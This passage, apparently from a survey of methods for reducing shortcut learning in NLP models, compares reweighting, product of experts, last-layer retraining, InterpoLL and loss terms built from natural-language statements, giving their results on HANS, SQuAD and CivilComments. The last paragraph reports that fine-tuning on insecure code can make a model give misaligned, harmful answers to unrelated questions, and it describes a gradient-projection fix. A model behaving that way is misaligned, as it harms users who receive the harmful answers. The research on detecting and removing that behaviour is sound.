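Researchers can also weaken a cue by giving existing examples different weights in the loss. Suppose 80 of the 100 pairs with "not" are contradictions, 10 are entailments and 10 are neutral. If each contradiction counts one-eighth as much as each of the other pairs, "not" no longer predicts the label. Finding suitable weights is harder when thousands of words must meet this condition at once.

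Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted NLI and duplicate-question data in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. The weights greatly reduced the correlations between individual words and labels, but models trained on the weighted data still showed strong signs of the same biases. The bias became worse for pairs of adjacent words.

This is hard to explain if a model simply copies the single-word correlations in its data. The model may instead learn combinations of words, which the weights did not balance. Or the weights may have little influence on the final model, because a large network can eventually fit nearly every training example, whatever its weight.

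Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make a more general case against balancing in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Balancing single words leaves combinations that still predict the label, such as "not bad" and "not good" in film reviews. Researchers could balance longer and longer combinations, but if they removed everything that predicts the label, a model would have nothing to learn. Some correlations also reflect common sense and world knowledge that a model should have. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving examples more context, letting models decline to answer, and relying less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

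Their argument shows that complete balance is the wrong goal, but the HANS-like pairs are evidence that weakening one known cue can still help.

### Training with a biased partner

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, keep the data and change the training objective. They first train a small bias model that sees only the cue, then combine its predictions with those of the main model:

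p(y | x) ∝ p_bias(y | x) · p_main(y | x).

The loss depends on the combined prediction of the bias model and the main model, but training adjusts only the main model. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone. This way of combining models is called a product of experts.

The formula comes from splitting the input x into the cue, b, and everything else, r. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | b, r) ∝ p(y | r) · p(b | y, r).

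Now assume that, once we know the label, r tells us nothing more about the cue. Then p(b | y, r) is just p(b | y), which is proportional to p(y | b) / p(y), and so

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | r) · p(y | b) / p(y).

If the labels are equally common, p(y) is constant and drops out. The bias model supplies p(y | b), which encourages the main model to learn p(y | r), the prediction based on everything except the cue.

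Suppose every word of a hypothesis occurs in its premise, and the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The untrained main model gives each label 1/3, so the combined prediction is the same as the bias model's. The loss is −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11 if the correct label is entailment and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 if it is neutral. In standard training, the loss would be ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in both cases.

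How much the main model learns from a pair depends on the gradient. For the model's score on the correct label, the gradient has size 1 − p, where p is the combined probability of that label. The gradient size is 0.10 for the entailed pair and 0.95 for the neutral one, compared with 0.67 for both in standard training. If the bias model made the same prediction for all of MNLI's full-overlap pairs, the 261 exceptions would at first have about as much total influence as the 2,158 pairs that fit the rule (261 × 0.95 ≈ 248, against 2,158 × 0.10 ≈ 216).

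Clark and colleagues tested the method on planted cues, which let them measure how well a model does without the cue. They added a code to the start of each MNLI hypothesis and trained a network similar to ESIM. The code matched the label 80% of the time in one version and only 3% of the time in another, where it usually ruled out one label. In a third version, the code was usually reliable, but a second code at the end of the hypothesis showed when the first was random. In the test data, the first code was always random.

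| Training method | Code suggests a label | Code rules out a label | Code's reliability varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Product with a learned exponent | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Standard, with random codes in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting here multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias model assigns to the correct label. It helped little with the second cue because the bias model assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. The product of experts recovered 72% of the accuracy lost to the first cue and 85% of that lost to the second.

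It recovered only 55% for the third cue, which breaks the independence assumption. The second code showed when the bias model would be unreliable, and the main model learned to cancel the bias model's prediction. When the first code was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that code indicated, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%. To fix this, Clark and colleagues raise p_bias to a power, g(x), that the main model learns for each example. The power was close to 0 when the first code was random and averaged 1.9 when it was reliable.

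### Results on HANS and SQuAD

The gains are smaller and less certain for natural cues. The table shows BERT's results on HANS, with ranges across training runs taken from the notes Clark and colleagues published with their code.

| Training method | HANS, average | HANS, lowest and highest run | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.4% | 58.0–66.0% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 62.5–74.5% | 83.5% |
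| Product of experts | 67.9% | 60.6–71.5% | 83.0% |
| Learned exponent | 64.0% | 57.5–68.0% | 84.3% |
| Learned exponent with penalty | 66.2% | 60.6–68.6% | 84.0% |

The worst run with the product of experts scored lower than the best run with standard training. Simple reweighting did at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

The penalty in the last row discourages the main model from setting the exponent to zero and ignoring the bias model. Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data, so they chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, a weakness they acknowledge. A score obtained this way is likely to be too high, because the setting was chosen for happening to do best on those examples.

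Even without tuning, the method uses knowledge of the test. For HANS, the bias model's inputs included whether every word in the hypothesis appeared in the premise and whether the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise. These are almost exactly the rules that HANS targets.

The same issue arises with Jia and Liang's SQuAD passages, where the bias model picks sentences that share important words with the question. One version ignores pronouns and numbers because the misleading sentences never share these with the question. The table gives F1 scores with this tailored version and with a more general one.

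| Training method | AddSent, tailored | SQuAD, tailored | AddSent, general | SQuAD, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.5 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts | 47.2 | 78.6 | 44.4 | 78.2 |
| Learned exponent with penalty | 51.8 | 75.9 | 48.3 | 74.1 |

The largest gain on AddSent, 9.3 points, came with a loss of 4.7 points on SQuAD. Some loss on ordinary data is expected, since the cue does help there. But Clark and colleagues suspect that the method also lowers the score by effectively reducing the amount of training data, because the main model learns little from examples the bias model already gets right. The loss on SQuAD therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score came from the shortcut.

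### Retraining only the last layer

A fine-tuned encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, which the model's last layer uses to score each label. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, keeps the encoder fixed and trains a new last layer on the same number of examples from each group. With one cue and three labels there are six groups, because the cue can be present or absent for each label. If this works, the encoder's output already contained the information needed, and the problem was only in how the original last layer used it.

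Ravuru and Srivastava compared this method with the product of experts. They formed the groups automatically, using the lines of code that detect each cue. They also tried a weighted product of experts that gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. The table shows average accuracy across three runs.

| Training method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa |
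|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | no gain | no gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |

Half the HANS pairs are entailed, so J is twice the overall accuracy minus 100. By this calculation, the weighted product of experts raised BERT's J from about 5 to 30, while MNLI accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. This supports the view that the cues contribute to the failure, but most of it remains. The result varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

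On CivilComments, last-layer retraining did best and lowered BERT's overall accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.0%. BERT's encoder evidently already contained much of the information needed to classify comments that mention an identity. The retrained model's worst-group score was similar to the 70.1% reported in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups.

The same method did not help on NLI and lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer cannot correct patterns of sentence structure that are spread across three labels. The encoder may never have learned to represent who did what to whom in a usable form. But MNLI also has so few exceptions with full overlap that the balanced groups may not have contained enough for the model to learn from.

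A model with higher worst-group accuracy can still make more errors of one kind. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two sets of cues for a product of experts on CivilComments: their own, which include mentions of identities, and the ten insults with the highest PMI. Worst-group accuracy was 69.3% with the insults and 66.0% with their own cues. But for each of the eight identities, the model trained with their own cues wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments and missed more toxic ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

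As a negative control, they also applied the repairs to the IMDB film reviews, targeting sentiment words that BERT had not relied on in their earlier test. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 92.1% to 91.9% with last-layer retraining and 92.0% with the product of experts. We would expect this if the words were not acting as shortcuts, but they ran the experiment only once and only on in-distribution data.

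The gains on HANS did not extend to other NLI datasets. BERT trained with the product of experts reached 80.2% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 80.1% after standard training. On the three rounds of ANLI, it scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9%, all below the 33% expected from guessing. A model can therefore rely less on the named cues without becoming much better at NLI in general.

### Methods that need no named cue

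Methods that require researchers to name the cue in advance can correct only the shortcuts they already know about. *Learning from others' mistakes* avoids this limitation by using a weak model as the biased model in a product of experts. A weak model tends to learn easy regularities first, so the examples it gets wrong are likely to include exceptions to them.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also start from a weak model's errors. Their method, InterpoLL, has three steps:

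1. Train a small version of BERT, and treat the examples it gets wrong as exceptions and the rest as ordinary examples.
2. Pair each ordinary example with a random exception that has the same label.
3. Mix the encoder's representations of the two, and train the main model to predict the label from the mixture.

For an ordinary example xᵢ and an exception xⱼ, the mixture is

z = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ),

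where f is the encoder and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The ordinary example always makes up at least half the mixture. An entailed pair with high overlap, for instance, is mixed with an entailed pair that the weak model got wrong, perhaps because it had low overlap. The cue becomes weaker, but the label stays correct.

The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI, FEVER or QQP, averaged over five runs.

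| Training method | Cue named in advance? | HANS | Symmetric FEVER | PAWS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 62.4% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 84.9% |
| Product of experts | Yes | 69.7% | 61.9% | 51.3% | 83.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 72.3% | 62.7% | 53.5% | 84.4% |
| Weak model as partner | No | 71.8% | 62.1% | 53.2% | 83.8% |
| InterpoLL | No | 75.6% | 68.7% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

Performance apparently drops little when the cue isn't named. Even after large gains, every score in the PAWS column is below the roughly 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". Some of the gain may come from answering "paraphrase" less often.

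Korakakis and colleagues also tested several methods on the GLUE-X suite. Standard training averaged 69.3%. The weak-partner method, which had gained more than nine points on HANS, averaged only 69.5%. The best of the earlier methods they tried averaged 69.9%, and InterpoLL averaged 72.4%. This is some evidence that InterpoLL's benefits are broader, but its developers ran the comparison.

Their result for last-layer retraining contradicts Ravuru and Srivastava's, since one study reports a gain of about ten points on HANS and the other reports none. The studies may have formed their groups differently, but their scores for unrepaired BERT also differ, with 62.4% in one and 52.4% in the other. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from the weighted product of experts. Tu and colleagues got BERT to 62.5% on HANS just by training it for longer. A repaired model should therefore be compared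 only with an untreated model from the same study, trained for the same time.

Using a model's errors to select exceptions also selects mislabelled examples. Korakakis and colleagues report that their weak model found 95.1% of the known exceptions in MNLI, but this figure doesn't measure how many other examples it selected, and a model that got every example wrong would find 100% of the exceptions.

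To test the effect of wrong labels, they changed 5% of the training labels at random. InterpoLL then scored 64.8% on MNLI, while the other repairs scored between 35.1% and 38.3%. Standard training fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. Such a large drop from so few errors is surprising, so the comparison needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Whether the model still encodes the cue

A repaired model that relies less on the cue may still contain information about it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* finds that some repairs make the cue easier to extract from a model's representations. Korakakis and colleagues repeated the measurement on MNLI using the compression ratio C, which is higher when the cue is easier to extract.

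| Training method | Word overlap | Subsequence | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Product of experts | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Weak model as partner | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| InterpoLL | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both forms of the product of experts made the cues easier to extract. Last-layer retraining changed almost nothing, which makes sense because it does not update the encoder. InterpoLL's ratios are slightly lower than those of standard training, but the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

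These results rule out that a product of experts works by making the main model unable to detect the cue, but they do not show that the repaired model still uses it. A model may need to detect when the words match to avoid answering "entailment" every time they do. Another possibility is that the main model detects the cue in order to cancel the bias model's prediction, as Clark and colleagues' main model learned to do with their planted code.

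Erasing the cue altogether can do more harm. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed the directions in BERT's representation associated with each cue, its MNLI score fell by about 15 points. A good NLI model needs to respond to negation, so erasing it also removes useful information. The cue may still matter if someone later fine-tunes the repaired model on another biased dataset, because an easily extracted feature is easy to relearn.

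### Fine-tuning large language models

LLMs can also pick up the overlap rule from fine-tuning, and researchers can tell them in plain language which rule to avoid. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, turn such statements into part of the training loss. They write one statement that describes the right approach to the task and another that describes a tempting wrong one, and minimise

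L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋).

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₊ is the loss when the prompt includes the right statement, and L₋ is the loss when it includes the wrong one. The minus sign means that training makes the correct answer less likely after the wrong statement. They set γ to 0.1, so this term has a small weight. At test time, the prompt contains neither statement.

The first test of the method used 200 arithmetic examples that fit two rules equally well. Each example gave two numbers, and the answer was both the first plus 2 and the second minus 2. For the test pair (17, 5), the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After standard fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of test items and the second on 34.7%. After training with statements that favoured the first number, it followed the first rule 96.3% of the time. With statements that favoured the second number,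 it followed the second rule 100% of the time. The examples were the same in both cases, so the statements determined which rule the model learned.

For NLI, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two LLMs on a small part of MNLI.

| Model | Training method | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | J | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 99.9% | 39.2% | 39 | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right statement in the prompt | 98.9% | 42.3% | 41 | 91.7% |
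| Llama 3.1 8B | Both statements in the loss | 98.7% | 47.5% | 46 | 91.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Standard | 99.2% | 45.1% | 44 | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right statement in the prompt | 99.5% | 43.4% | 43 | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both statements in the loss | 99.0% | 50.3% | 49 | 92.9% |

With standard fine-tuning, both LLMs show the familiar pattern of nearly perfect accuracy on entailed pairs and less than 50% on the others. The new loss raises J by 5 to 7 points and barely lowers performance on MNLI. The researchers did not use HANS to choose their settings, so the objection about tuning on the test set does not apply to this gain. Even with the new loss, both models get about half the non-entailed pairs wrong.

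It is also unclear how much of the HANS gain depends on the minus sign, because Gao and colleagues do not report HANS results for a version without it. They did test such a version on comments about gender, training the model to give the correct answer after either statement. Llama's average F1 was 0.761 with standard training, 0.833 with this simpler version and 0.864 with the full method, so about 70% of the improvement there did not require the minus sign.

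Fine-tuning data can contain correlations that nobody has thought to describe. Fine-tuning an LLM to write insecure code, for example, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a spurious correlation between the task and the malicious persona behind the training examples. The method fine-tunes the model once, finds the strongest direction of change in each adjusted weight matrix, and then fine-tunes the original model again with that direction removed from every gradient. It requires no labels for the persona and leaves what the model learned in pretraining intact. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, the share of coherent but misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to zero, while success at the intended task, writing insecure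 code, fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In a smaller model trained on right-leaning financial posts, the method reduced the rightward shift on other political topics by more than half. It assumes that the unwanted feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and more strongly than the task does. A persona shared by a whole dataset may fit this assumption, but word overlap in MNLI probably does not, because it varies from one sentence pair to the next.
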